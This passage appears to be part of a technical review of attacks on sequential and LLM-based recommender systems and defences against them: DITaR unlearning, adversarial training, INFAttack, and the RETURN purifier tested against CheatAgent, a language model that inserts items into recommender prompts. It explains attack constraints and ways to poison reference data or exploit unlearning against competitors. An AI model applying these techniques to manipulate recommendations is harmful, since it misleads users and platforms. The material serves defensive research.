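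DITaR begins by training two models of each history. The collaborative model learns mainly from which items occur together, while the semantic model uses vectors that Llama 2 computes from item descriptions. The reasoning is that a genuine purchase usually makes sense in both, whereas a manipulator will find it hard to satisfy both at once. For each position in a history, DITaR computes four signals:

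- how much the two models' predictions differ
- how much their vectors differ
- how unusual the item's popularity is
- how badly the item fits the purchases around it

DITaR combines the signals into one score using learned weights, smooths that score across neighbouring positions, and compares it with a threshold. The threshold is deliberately low, so DITaR catches most fake orders but also flags some genuine purchases.

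### Why some fake orders stay

The influence function then separates harmful orders from harmless ones. For each flagged order i, DITaR computes

Inf(i) = −g_v · H⁻¹ ∇L(i, θ)

where g_v is the average gradient on a clean validation set. A positive value means that removing the order should lower the validation loss. DITaR corrects the model only for these orders.

In the one-parameter example with a single fake purchase, if nobody in the validation set buys the gadget after a tent, g_v is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 and Inf is −(0.1)(−0.9) = 0.09, so the fake purchase is harmful. If 30% of validation customers do, g_v is −0.2 and Inf is −0.18. The fake purchase has then moved the score towards its correct value, so DITaR leaves it alone.

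Qin and colleagues found that semantic fake orders consistently made recommendations worse, repetitive ones had mixed effects, and sequential ones made recommendations better. They suggest that swapping purchases works like data augmentation, which trains a model on slightly varied copies of the data so that it relies less on the exact sequence of purchases. The finding that fake orders can help therefore rests largely on sequential orders, which change when purchases appear in the history but add no false purchases.

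The filter is also meant to protect genuine purchases that the detector flagged by mistake. On Amazon Beauty with SASRec, DITaR's NDCG at 10 was 0.203 with the filter and 0.194 without it. Retraining scored 0.197, which DITaR exceeded only with the filter.

"Harmful" here means harmful to average accuracy, so an order that promotes the gadget to customers who might well buy it could pass the filter and give the manipulator the exposure they wanted. DITaR also scores orders one at a time, so it could miss a group of orders that do little damage individually.

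### Correcting the parameters

Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. DITaR uses gradient ascent, which moves them the opposite way, to make the harmful orders less likely under the model. It then takes a much smaller ordinary step on clean data D_c:

θ_m = θ_t + η₁ Σ ∇L(i, θ_t), summed over the harmful orders

θ_(t+1) = θ_m − η₂ × (average gradient of the loss on D_c at θ_m), with η₂ much smaller than η₁

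The clean step matters because ascent has no natural stopping point. In the example, ascent alone with η₁ = 0.05 takes the gadget's score from 0.1 to 0.055, 0.008 and then −0.042, past the correct value of 0. DITaR also monitors validation accuracy to decide when to stop.

Both safeguards need data that the platform knows to be clean. This is hard to obtain when the fake orders are inside ordinary customers' accounts, and one undetected fake in the validation set could make similar fakes look beneficial.

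### Accuracy and time compared with retraining

The main tests altered 30% of users' histories, making fake orders 12% to 14% of all interactions. The table gives NDCG at 10. The test ranks the true next item against a random sample of other items rather than the whole catalogue, so the scores are higher than in most of the experiments above. SISA, RecEraser and UltraRE split the training data into ten parts, train a model on each part and combine the results, so a deletion requires retraining only the affected parts.

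| Dataset and model | Trained on clean data | Retrained without fakes | Best of the three splitting methods | DITaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, SASRec | 0.245 | 0.241 | 0.212 | 0.247 |
| MovieLens-1M, GRU4Rec | 0.244 | 0.237 | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| MovieLens-1M, BERT4Rec | 0.279 | 0.267 | 0.244 | 0.276 |
| Beauty, SASRec | 0.204 | 0.197 | 0.182 | 0.203 |
| Beauty, GRU4Rec | 0.181 | 0.174 | 0.172 | 0.173 |
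| Beauty, BERT4Rec | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.178 | 0.197 |
| Yelp2018, SASRec | 0.316 | 0.307 | 0.280 | 0.313 |
| Yelp2018, GRU4Rec | 0.317 | 0.273 | 0.288 | 0.311 |
| Yelp2018, BERT4Rec | 0.403 | 0.387 | 0.352 | 0.392 |

DITaR beat retraining in eight of the nine comparisons, usually by 1% to 4%. The 14% gain for GRU4Rec on Yelp2018 is probably due to a poor retraining run, since even a splitting method beat retraining there. Retraining has less data to learn from because the fake orders had replaced genuine ones, so removing them leaves gaps. DITaR also benefits from extra training on clean data.

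Qin and colleagues leave out the most important comparison in these tests, the accuracy of the unrepaired model, so readers can't tell how much damage the fake orders did or how much of it DITaR undid. A model that the fake orders had barely harmed would score close to the clean one without any repair. The paper also doesn't report the promoted items' exposure.

DITaR took 5 epochs in every test, while retraining took 100 to 180. This suggests that DITaR is 20 to 36 times faster, but the study reports no running times, and the epoch counts exclude training the two detection models and computing the influence scores.

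### Repair in other tests

In the IFRU experiments on a book-rating dataset, IFRU repaired a matrix factorisation model in at most 0.016 seconds, compared with 12 to 17 seconds for retraining. For LightGCN, it took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds instead of two to three minutes. RecEraser was slower than full retraining because the bad data were spread across all its parts. On average, IFRU recovered between 88% and 103% of the accuracy that retraining recovered. However, the bad data were randomly reversed ratings, which are easier to undo than a coordinated attempt to promote an item. *Obliviate* (2026) also notes that IFRU needs a lot of memory.

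*ERASE* (Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter, 2026) reports a more realistic benchmark. Team leaders at European companies told the researchers that deletions take effect only at the next weekly or monthly retraining, which can take a day. The researchers added spam equal to 1% of the training data, then removed it in batches of 256 spam users. On a dataset of shopping sessions, SCIF, an influence-function method that updates only selected parameters, came within 0.02% of the NDCG of a model retrained without the spam. The other methods that completed the task had NDCG between 21% and almost 100% lower than the retrained model's. On a music dataset, SCIF's NDCG was 4.6% lower and the others' at least 17% lower.

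SCIF was the most consistent method, but on large datasets it was sometimes only about ten times faster than retraining. Lubitzsch and colleagues consider a method ready for use if it is a thousand times faster than retraining and loses no more than about 1%, and most methods failed that test. The spam consisted of whole fake sessions, so the benchmark doesn't show how well SCIF would remove single false items from genuine histories.

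Attackers could exploit the repair. Lubitzsch and colleagues warn that if unlearning pushes down the items that spam promotes, an attacker could submit spam for a competitor's item and wait for the platform to unlearn the spam. DITaR's gradient ascent seems vulnerable to the same attack, because it makes the model less likely to predict the item in each harmful order.

Nobody has tested DITaR against CREAT. CREAT's limit on statistical change might hide its false items from DITaR's detector, and any false item the detector misses continues to affect the model. Full retraining has the same weakness, because retraining on data with unidentified poison teaches the new model the same false association, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*.

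DITaR corrects the model's parameters but keeps the stored histories at their original length, with the false items still in them. Even if the repair were perfect, the model would take the gadget as input on Ana's next visit, and it would learn from the gadget again in the next full training run unless the platform also corrected her history.

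## Items swapped in one user's history: training sequential recommenders to withstand it

Swapping an item in a user's history can mislead a sequential recommender even if the model has never trained on false data. *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders* (Yue, Zeng et al., 2022) presents an attack of this kind and two defences against it. Both defences train the model on altered histories so that it depends less on any single item. Adversarial personalized ranking (APR) instead perturbs the model's parameters.

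### What the attacker may change

The attacker in this study knows everything about a finished model but cannot alter it. Only one user's history x can change, and the new history x′ has to meet two conditions:

x′ differs from x in at most z positions

cos(x_i, x′_i) ≥ τ for every position i

The limit z is 2 on MovieLens-1M, where histories average 165 films, and 1 on the other datasets. In the second condition, cos is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the old and new items, and τ is 0.5. Both limits are meant to keep the altered history from looking suspicious.

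Suppose the headlamp's vector is (0.9, 0.1). A torch at (0.6, 0.6) has a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the headlamp, so the attacker may swap them. A string of fairy lights at (0.1, 0.8) has a similarity of only 0.23, so the attacker may not make that swap. The same condition excludes most accidental taps on unrelated items. This study tests only resistance to attacks, which *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) treats as a separate kind of robustness from tolerance of noisy data.

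The study tests untargeted and targeted attacks. Its targeted attacks always promote an item. In the untargeted attack, the attacker can't know what Ana will buy next, so they try to demote whichever item the model currently ranks first.

The attacker also needs a way to change another user's history. Yue and colleagues name malware and forged web requests as possible methods, but their experiments start with histories that are already altered, so they don't show how often either method would succeed.

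### Training on random blends of similar items

Dirichlet neighbourhood sampling replaces some items during training with random blends of similar ones. Two items are neighbours if their cosine similarity is at least 0.5, and an item's neighbourhood also includes its neighbours' neighbours. The item vectors change as the model learns, so the method recomputes the neighbourhoods every ten epochs.

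For an item whose neighbourhood is c_1, …, c_m, the method draws random weights and uses them to average the neighbours' vectors:

(η_1, …, η_m) ~ Dirichlet(α_1, …, α_m)

e(η) = Σ η_j e(c_j)

Here e(c_j) is the vector of neighbour c_j. A Dirichlet distribution produces weights that are never negative and add up to 1, so the blend lies between the neighbours. A neighbour's average weight is its α divided by the sum of all the α values. Yue and colleagues set α to 1 for direct neighbours and 0.5 for neighbours' neighbours.

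Suppose the headlamp's direct neighbours are a lantern at (0.8, 0.3) and the torch. The fairy lights also belong to the neighbourhood, because they are similar to the torch. The average weights are then 0.4 for the lantern, 0.4 for the torch and 0.2 for the fairy lights. If one draw gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blend is

0.5 × (0.8, 0.3) + 0.3 × (0.6, 0.6) + 0.2 × (0.1, 0.8) = (0.60, 0.49)

The model trains on Ana's history with this blend in place of the headlamp. About half the items in each history are replaced in the same way, with new weights every time.

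An attacker has to insert a whole item rather than a blend, and this difference matters more in large neighbourhoods. If an item has 100 direct neighbours, the largest of its 100 random weights averages only about 5%. Nearly every blend is then close to the centre of the neighbourhood and unlike any single item an attacker could insert. Smaller values of α would produce blends closer to real items, but Yue and colleagues did not try other values.

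### Searching for the worst blend

Random blends may miss the changes that do the most harm, so the other defence, adversarial training, searches for them. It gives every item in the catalogue a weight, starting with 1 for the real item and 0 for all the others. It then shifts the weights in the direction that raises the model's loss fastest:

η ← η + ε g/‖g‖

η ← max(η, 0) / Σ max(η, 0)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and ε is the step size. The second line sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The weights let the search move gradually from one item towards another, which would be impossible if each position had to hold exactly one item.

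Suppose the loss rises fastest when the vector in the headlamp's position moves in the direction (−1, 1). Each item's gradient is then the dot product of its vector with (−1, 1). In a catalogue of four items, one step with ε = 1 has the following effect.

| Item | Vector | Gradient | Weight before | After the step | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlamp | (0.9, 0.1) | −0.8 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
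| Lantern | (0.8, 0.3) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.43 | 0 |
| Torch | (0.6, 0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairy lights | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The new blend is (0.38, 0.56), which is about two-thirds fairy lights. The attacker could not replace the headlamp with fairy lights, so adversarial training also prepares the model for changes the attack does not allow.

Yue and colleagues repeat the step three times for about half of the items in each history, then train on both the original and the altered version. Each round of training therefore needs three extra gradient calculations. The method also needs memory for the weights, because each altered position has one weight for every item in the catalogue, and the largest catalogue tested had 57,638 items.

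### How much the swaps hurt, and how much training helped

The researchers trained four models: NARM, SASRec, BERT4Rec and Locker, a relative of BERT4Rec with extra layers for short-range patterns. They trained each on five datasets: Amazon Beauty, two sizes of MovieLens, LastFM (music) and Steam (games). The table shows SASRec's NDCG at 10 under the untargeted attack. The last three columns show how much the attack lowered NDCG with each kind of training.

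| Dataset | Items swapped | Clean | Attacked | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, Dirichlet | Loss, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 1 | 0.325 | 0.185 | 0.140 | 0.127 | 0.093 |
| MovieLens-1M | 2 | 0.546 | 0.144 | 0.402 | 0.299 | 0.228 |
| MovieLens-20M | 1 | 0.762 | 0.640 | 0.122 | 0.091 | 0.067 |
| LastFM | 1 | 0.679 | 0.589 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| Steam | 1 | 0.599 | 0.407 | 0.192 | 0.122 | 0.120 |

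On MovieLens-1M, swapping two films in a history of about 165 cut SASRec's accuracy by 74%. An older attack, SimAlter, also uses similar items but lowered NDCG only from 0.546 to 0.545. Most swaps of similar items are therefore probably harmless, and the damage depends on which swaps the attacker chooses.

Performance fell most on MovieLens-1M, although it is denser than every other dataset except LastFM. This conflicts with Yue and colleagues' suggestion that dense data make a model more robust. MovieLens-1M was also the only dataset where the attacker could swap two items, which may explain more of the difference than density does.

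Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, adversarial training reduced the NDCG lost to untargeted attacks by an average of 34.4%, and Dirichlet sampling reduced it by 28.5%. These averages weight every combination equally, even those where the attack did little. For example, BERT4Rec on LastFM lost 0.026 without a defence and 0.006 with adversarial training, which counts as a 77% reduction. Adversarial training was the better defence in most cases, but for BERT4Rec on Beauty it cut the loss by only 14%, compared with 49% for Dirichlet sampling.

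The overall averages don't support the claim in Yue and colleagues' introduction that the defences reduce the effect of attacks by over 50% on multiple datasets. For untargeted attacks, adversarial training reduced the effect by more than 50% on average only on LastFM. For targeted attacks, the average reduction over the 20 combinations was about 42%.

The claim holds better for targeted attacks on less popular items. Adversarial training reduced the promoted items' gain in NDCG by 73.8% for the least popular third of the catalogue, 58.2% for the middle third and only 27.0% for the most popular third. This pattern is useful because sellers of obscure items have more to gain from promotion. Popular items were also the easiest to promote before adversarial training, perhaps because they have more neighbours and so give the attacker more possible swaps.

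On MovieLens-1M, SASRec ranked a target film in the top ten for 16.5% of users before the attack and 36.0% after it, averaged over the 15 target films. The test probably ranked each film against a small sample of others, because in a ranking of all 3,416 films, the average film would be in the top ten for only about 0.3% of users. So the 36.0% doesn't mean that 36.0% of users would see the film on their home page.

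### Accuracy without an attack

The percentages above compare each model with itself before and after an attack. This can make a defence look better than it is, because a model that is less accurate to begin with has less accuracy to lose. Averages over the five datasets allow a fairer comparison for adversarial training. The attacked scores below are the clean NDCG at 10 minus the reported loss.

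| Model | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.399 | 0.428 |
| SASRec | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.393 | 0.477 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.578 | 0.579 | 0.389 | 0.458 |
| Locker | 0.602 | 0.593 | 0.437 | 0.464 |

Adversarial training made SASRec and BERT4Rec slightly more accurate on clean histories and much more accurate on altered ones. It helped NARM less. The attack reduced NARM's accuracy by 0.054 less than before, but nearly half of that improvement came from NARM being 0.025 less accurate on clean histories. Locker also became a little less accurate on clean histories. A platform that rarely faces attacks might reasonably choose not to train NARM this way, whereas for SASRec the only real drawback seems to be longer training.

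### An attacker who knows the parameters

In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters. This makes the test demanding, because a failed attack can't be explained by the attacker having to guess how the model works. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that assuming this access makes their attack less practical in the real world.

A determined attacker might get close to it, though. In *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, Yue, He and colleagues (2021) trained copies of sequential recommenders using only the ranked lists that the originals returned for made-up histories. Attacks designed on the copies also worked on the originals. They also cite earlier research in which forged requests added false views to users' histories on YouTube, Amazon and Google Search, so attackers could tamper with histories on real sites at the time.

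Copies have since improved. In *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that their copies' top-ten lists agreed with the originals' by 63% to 76% on MovieLens-1M, depending on the model, and by 36% to 47% on Beauty. Their attack favours items that often appear with the promoted one, so the altered history looks natural. They conclude that defences should check whether a history makes sense as behaviour, as well as look for odd statistics.

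There is little evidence that this attack is hard to notice, only one user's altered history, in which the promoted film and two other added films each appear twice. On MovieLens-1M, the attack also adds ten items to a history, compared with two swaps in the 2022 study.

Even an attacker who knows the model's parameters may not find the most harmful swap. The 2022 attack approximates it with a single gradient calculation, so the worst one or two swaps could do at least as much damage as reported. For a single swap, a platform could find the worst case by testing every possibility. An average Beauty history has nine items and the catalogue has 12,101, which makes 108,900 possible altered histories, and fewer once the similarity limit applies. Running the model on all of them is feasible for a sample of users. Two swaps in an average MovieLens-1M history allow about 160 billion possibilities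 before the similarity limit, which is too many to test, so the platform would need a certificate.

Yue and colleagues leave certificates of robustness to future work. Randomised smoothing, a common way to obtain them, adds random noise to the input many times and proves a guarantee about the combined result. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that this is difficult for recommenders, because an item is either in a history or not, and changing an item changes the history's meaning.

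The similarity limit may also make the defence look stronger than it is. The limit depends on the model's own item vectors, which defensive training changes. If training moved similar items further apart, the attacker would have fewer permitted swaps. Counting the permitted swaps for each model would settle this, but Yue and colleagues don't report the counts.

### INFAttack and the return to training data

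In December 2024, Du, Chen and colleagues introduced INFAttack in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* and tested it on the same four models and five datasets. INFAttack uses an influence function, the tool DITaR uses for repair, to estimate which added items would most promote the target.

Although the study has "profile pollution" in its title, it attacks the training data rather than a fixed model. The attacker may add items to every user's training history, and the platform then trains on the altered histories, as with the fake orders in the previous section. This requires far more access than changing what one person sees, and more than even CREAT, which alters only a tenth of the training histories.

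With SASRec on MovieLens-1M, INFAttack raised the share of users with a target item in their top ten from 13.5% to 48.7%. Du and colleagues report 35.3% for the 2022 attack. However, their figures for that attack on LastFM and MovieLens-20M are identical to those in the 2022 paper for three of the four models, and the 2022 models were not retrained. The comparison may therefore mix two kinds of attack, at least on those datasets.

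Du and colleagues did not test any defences and left robust training to future work. The 2022 results do not show how well either defence would work against INFAttack, because a model that trains on false items learns from them as if they were real.

The closest evidence comes from the CREAT experiments, in which Su and colleagues tested the 2022 adversarial training as a defence. It removed only about 27% of the exposure gained by CREAT, a newer attack than the one it was designed to resist. Against that earlier attack, from 2022, it removed 39% on NARM and 51% on BERT4Rec. Su and colleagues conclude that no effective defence against attacks like CREAT exists yet.

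### Later defences and adaptive attacks

Several later methods choose the training disturbance differently. Tan, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust and Accurate Sequential Recommendation with Cascade-guided Adversarial Training*, start from the observation that sequential models are most sensitive to the latest items. In their example, a user opens a video by mistake, goes back, and finds that all the recommendations have changed.

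Their explanation is that early items get more practice. Ana's tent is part of the input for every later prediction, while her latest purchase has not yet been part of the input for any. Cascade-guided training therefore divides the disturbance for each item by a score:

C(t) = 1 + T − t + (a term for the same item in other users' histories)

T is the length of the history and t is the item's position in it. If we ignore the last term, Ana's five purchases score 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the water filter gets five times as much disturbance as the tent. On four datasets, Tan and colleagues found that this training improved both accuracy and resistance to replaced items, compared with ordinary training and with adversarial training that disturbs every position equally.

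Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarially Robust Sequential Recommendation through Generalizable Perturbations*, avoid the gradient search. Their method, PDSR, uses a simple module to generate altered histories and trains the model to give the original and altered versions similar representations. It gave better protection than four other defences in tests with two attack methods, four models and five datasets.

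More recent work on adversarial training has partly moved to other inputs. *Band Together* (2026) defends recommenders that use pictures and descriptions of items against attackers who alter those pictures or descriptions rather than a user's history. Because the defender doesn't know which item an attacker will promote, the method treats every item as a possible target. The method may not carry over to swapped items in a history, because a swap can't be made gradually smaller the way a change to a picture can.

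An adaptive attack on the 2022 defences would search for swaps that a defended model still handles badly, for instance by trying many candidates instead of relying on one gradient. Adversarial training can make gradients less informative without removing the harmful swaps, and only this kind of search would show whether those swaps remain. Yue and colleagues seem to have attacked each defended model directly, which is better than reusing histories altered for the ordinary model, but they did not redesign the attack. Su and colleagues did not adapt CREAT to the defence either. Their results therefore probably overstate the protection against an attacker who studies the defence first.

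Every method in this section also requires the platform to retrain the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (2025) calls this extremely time-consuming for recommenders built on large language models and proposes cleaning the history at inference time instead.

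## Cleaning a history before it is read: RETURN

A recommender built on a large language model receives a user's history as part of a prompt, and adding a few items to that history can change its answer. P5, an early and widely used example, gives each item a number. Given a prompt listing items 123, 415 and 928 as user 235's history, for example, it generates the number of the next item to recommend. TALLRec uses titles instead. Given the titles a user liked and disliked, it predicts whether the user would like another specified title.

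Sellers can also influence the prompt directly through item titles. *GuardAgent* (2026) presents a defence against merchants who word their item text to win recommendations, and *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* describes P-Scanner, a language model trained to recognise suspicious titles. Both defences screen the text of items, whereas RETURN checks which items are in a history.

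Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for LLM-based recommenders, because each of its extra gradient calculations involves far more parameters than in SASRec. A new kind of disturbance may then require another round of training. In *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation*, Ning, Fan and Li give this computation as their reason for leaving the model unchanged, although they don't measure it. Their method, RETURN, removes or replaces suspect items just before the history goes into the prompt, a step called purification.

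### Scoring how well each item fits

RETURN needs a reference set of other users' histories. It counts how often each pair of items occurs one position apart, two positions apart, and so on. The distance matters because people often buy a phone and a phone case one after the other, but seldom a phone and a sofa. For each item i in the history, RETURN then computes

o_ij = C_d(i, j) / Σ_z C_d(i, z)

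A_i = Σ o_ij, summed over the other items j in the history

Here d is the distance between i and j in the user's history, and C_d(i, j) is the number of times the two items occur that far apart in the reference. The sum over z covers the whole catalogue, so o_ij is the share of item i's neighbours at that distance that are item j. A low A_i means item i rarely occurs with the others.

Suppose a user's history is skirt, tie, heels. The skirt and the heels are two positions apart, and the tie is next to both. The scores below use invented counts.

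| Item | Neighbours at each distance | With skirt | With tie | With heels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skirt | 100 | – | 1 | 20 | 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21 |
| Tie | 50 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 |
| Heels | 80 | 20 | 1 | – | 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 |

The tie fits worst. Its score is low but above 0, so RETURN replaces it. If the tie had never occurred next to a skirt or heels in the reference, its score would be 0 and RETURN would delete it. RETURN replaces low-scoring items because deleting too many would leave the recommender with little history to use.

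RETURN picks the replacement with the highest total share among the neighbours of the remaining items, weighting each share by that item's score. Suppose handbags make up 15% of the items next to skirts and 20% of those next to heels, while blouses make up 25% and 5%. The handbag scores 0.21 × 0.15 + 0.26 × 0.20 = 0.084 and the blouse 0.066, so the history becomes skirt, handbag, heels. Other misfits have little influence on the choice because their weights are low, but the prompt now contains an item that the user never chose.

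Popular items can also get low scores. If customers buy plain socks with everything, skirts make up no larger a share of the socks' neighbours than they do of an unrelated item's neighbours, so the socks score about as badly as an item that doesn't belong.

### Ten cleaned copies and a vote

The number of false items in a history is unknown, so RETURN makes ten copies and cleans each by a different amount. For each copy, it draws a number from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.5, usually getting three or four, and cleans that many of the lowest-scoring items. The recommender produces a list from each copy, and a vote across these lists decides the final one. PORE also uses a vote, but over many models trained on different users, while RETURN uses one model and provides no certificate.

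The order of the scores is the same for every copy, so two copies with the same number of cleaned items are identical. Ten copies therefore contain only a few different histories, which may be why changing the number of copies made little difference in the experiments.

RETURN also has no threshold for leaving a history alone. It cleans three or four items whether or not anybody has tampered with them.

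### Tests with three inserted items

The main tests used CheatAgent, an attack in which a language model chooses items to insert so that the recommender makes mistakes. It added three items to each test history. Ning and colleagues tested P5 with items numbered either sequentially or randomly. Unlike random numbering, sequential numbering tends to give nearby numbers to items that occur together in users' histories, which helps P5 learn which items go together. The table shows the Hit Ratio at 5.

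| Dataset and numbering | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, best other defence | Attacked, RETURN | Clean, RETURN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, sequential | 0.2116 | 0.0646 | 0.1303 | 0.1384 | 0.1675 |
| Taobao, sequential | 0.1420 | 0.0863 | 0.0935 | 0.1124 | 0.1006 |
| LastFM, sequential | 0.0404 | 0.0138 | 0.0220 | 0.0266 | 0.0376 |
| MovieLens-1M, random | 0.1058 | 0.0421 | 0.0626 | 0.0929 | 0.0944 |
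| Taobao, random | 0.1643 | 0.1012 | 0.1094 | 0.1317 | 0.1239 |
| LastFM, random | 0.0128 | 0.0101 | 0.0174 | 0.0138 | 0.0156 |

With sequential numbering, RETURN recovered about half of the lost accuracy on each dataset. On Taobao, an online shop, it recovered only 47%, although Ning and colleagues describe that result as close to the clean score. With random numbering, it recovered 80% on MovieLens-1M.

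The best other defence in four of the six rows was a perplexity filter, which deletes the three items that a language model rates least likely. On MovieLens-1M with sequential numbering, it did nearly as well as RETURN. Even deleting three items at random raised the Hit Ratio in that setting from 0.0646 to 0.0969, so the attack seems to depend on a precise combination of items. Some defences for ordinary text made recommendations worse. One split the prompt into different fragments, which broke up the item numbers and reduced the Hit Ratio to 0.0093.

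RETURN did worse than the perplexity filter on LastFM with random numbering, but P5 was so inaccurate with this numbering that these scores are weak evidence about any defence. The scores are consistent with a test group of 1,090 users. If the group was that size, the true next item was in the top five for 14 users before the attack, 11 after it, 15 with RETURN and 19 with the perplexity filter.

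The small number of users also matters because several of the additional tests used only LastFM. With sequential numbering, inserting three random items reduced the number of hits only from 44 to 41, so a few accidental clicks may do little harm. A single item chosen by CheatAgent reduced the hits from 44 to 20, and RETURN raised them to 33. RETURN took 0.86 seconds per recommendation, compared with about 0.3 seconds for the simplest defences.

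TALLRec needs ratings, so the researchers tested it only on MovieLens-1M. They measured AUC, the chance that the model scores a film the user liked above one the user disliked. RETURN substantially improved AUC under attack, which suggests that it also works for prompts made of titles.

Removing parts of RETURN had different effects on different datasets. These are again Hit Ratios at 5 under attack, with sequential numbering.

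| Version | MovieLens-1M | Taobao | LastFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RETURN | 0.1384 | 0.1124 | 0.0266 |
| Random counts | 0.0747 | 0.1008 | 0.0165 |
| Deletion only | 0.1093 | 0.1122 | 0.0248 |
| No vote | 0.1185 | 0.1006 | 0.0248 |

On MovieLens-1M, RETURN achieved little without accurate counts. On Taobao, more than half of its improvement remained when the counts were random, so that part can't come from knowledge of which items belong together. Replacing items instead of only deleting them helped on MovieLens-1M but made almost no difference on Taobao.

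### The cost when nobody has attacked

RETURN substantially reduced accuracy on clean histories in Ning and colleagues' tests, although they write that it can "almost maintain" it. On MovieLens-1M with sequential numbering, the Hit Ratio fell by 21%, from 0.2116 to 0.1675. On Taobao it fell by 29%, but that result may be a copying error, because all four reported scores are identical to those for the version without a vote when it was under attack. With random numbering, the loss on Taobao was still 25%.

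RETURN did worse on clean Taobao histories than on attacked ones. One explanation is that an attacked history contains three false items for RETURN to remove, while in a clean history it has to alter three or four genuine ones.

A platform that cleans every history therefore has to weigh the gain for attacked users against the loss for everyone else. On MovieLens-1M with sequential numbering, cleaning raises accuracy by 0.0738 for an attacked user and lowers it by 0.0441 for an unattacked user. The average improves only if more than 37% of users are under attack. The break-even point is 18% on the same dataset with random numbering and 57% on Taobao. Real attacks are unlikely to be that common, so RETURN would need a detector to choose which histories to clean.

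Ning and colleagues also found that 87% of the items recommended for clean histories were the same before and after cleaning. But they seem to have pooled all users' recommendations, and two pools can contain the same items even if many individuals receive different lists.

### A reference that fake accounts can reach

Ning and colleagues describe the reference as an external database and suggest using public data from sites such as Amazon or Yelp. In their experiments, however, they used the recommender's own training set, which is the data that fake accounts corrupt.

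Suppose ten fake accounts each add the history "skirt, tie, heels" to the reference in the earlier example. The tie then has 70 neighbours at a distance of one, including 11 skirts and 11 pairs of heels. Its score rises from 0.04 to 0.31, close to the skirt's new score of 0.37. In a longer history, RETURN might keep the tie and alter a genuine item. Obscure items are the easiest to disguise this way because they have the fewest real neighbours.

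In one experiment on LastFM, RETURN scored 29 hits with the original reference and 32 after the researchers added 30% noise to it. They explain that a little noise hardly changes the overall pattern of counts. That explanation is reasonable for scattered errors, but coordinated fake accounts would concentrate on a few pairs. Removing 15% of the reference reduced the hits to 18, because too little evidence remained about which items go together.

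An independent reference would avoid the first problem, but it may contain no record of items that are new or that only one shop sells. Those items would all score 0, and RETURN would delete any it selected for cleaning.

The tests also don't include an attacker who knows about RETURN. Such an attacker would choose items that often occur with the other items in the history.

### Unusual items that belong

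The tie may be in the history because the user wears ties or buys one for somebody else every birthday. RETURN can't distinguish these purchases from an attack because it measures only how rarely the items occur together. It is therefore likely to remove genuine items from the histories of people with varied tastes.

The average results on clean histories don't show how serious this is. If a tenth of users have varied tastes, and cleaning halves their Hit Ratio from 0.20 to 0.10 while everyone else's stays at 0.20, the average falls only to 0.19. In most of the actual tests the average fell by much more, but it doesn't show which users lost accuracy.

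The usual test can hide the harm completely. If someone's history is four-fifths camping gear and one-fifth opera recordings, the test item will usually be camping gear. Deleting the opera recordings might improve the recommender's score for that person, even though it would then stop suggesting opera. A better experiment would report results separately for users whose items seldom occur together, and check whether the recommender still suggests items that match their minor interests.

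Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Denoising Sequential Recommendation with Large Language Model Embeddings*, found that cleaners relying only on patterns of behaviour tend to delete rarely chosen items, including some that reflect real interests. They call this over-denoising. Their method, IADSR, also uses the meaning of item names, and it leaves a history unchanged if the names and the behaviour suggest very different interests. With SASRec on Amazon Beauty, it raised the Hit Ratio at 20 from 0.0554 to 0.0836. Item names can link an obscure tent peg to the other items in a camper's history, but they can't link climbing rope to opera for a user who likes both.

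Low similarity to the rest of a history is also weak evidence that an item is noise. In *Post-Training Denoising of User Profiles with LLMs in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation*, Dervishaj, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed the item least similar to the rest from each history without retraining the model. NDCG at 10 changed by −0.1% on MovieLens-1M, +1.5% on Yelp and +1.2% on Amazon music. Removing a random item instead changed it by +0.1%, +0.1% and +1.1%, respectively.

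In their main method, Dervishaj and colleagues ask a language model which one or two items to remove from a user's history, then test the suggestion on a held-out item that the user chose. If the removal doesn't raise that item's rank, they keep the original history. About half of the suggestions failed this test. Among users whose histories did change, the Hit Ratio at 20 rose by up to 11%, and the Hit Ratio at 10 by up to 13%. RETURN has no comparable check for each user. The check is imperfect because the held-out item may itself have been chosen by accident, and a single item can represent only one of the user's interests.

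Asking users about their interests would help only partly. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audited 698 news readers and found that their stated preferences included their most-read category in 77% of cases, but missed much of the variety in what they clicked.

### Clickbait in a genuine history

A misleading title or picture can persuade users to add an item to their own histories, so polluting a history doesn't require breaking into the account. Ning and colleagues give clickbait as the everyday threat behind their experiments.

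Misleading clicks may be common. In *Clicks can be Cheating*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) analysed 1.5 million clicks on TikTok videos. They counted a click as liked if the user gave a thumbs-up, saved the video or watched it to the end. Only 39% of clicks counted as liked, and for more than 60% of videos, fewer than half the clicks did. The other clicks don't prove that users were disappointed, since people often stop watching for other reasons.

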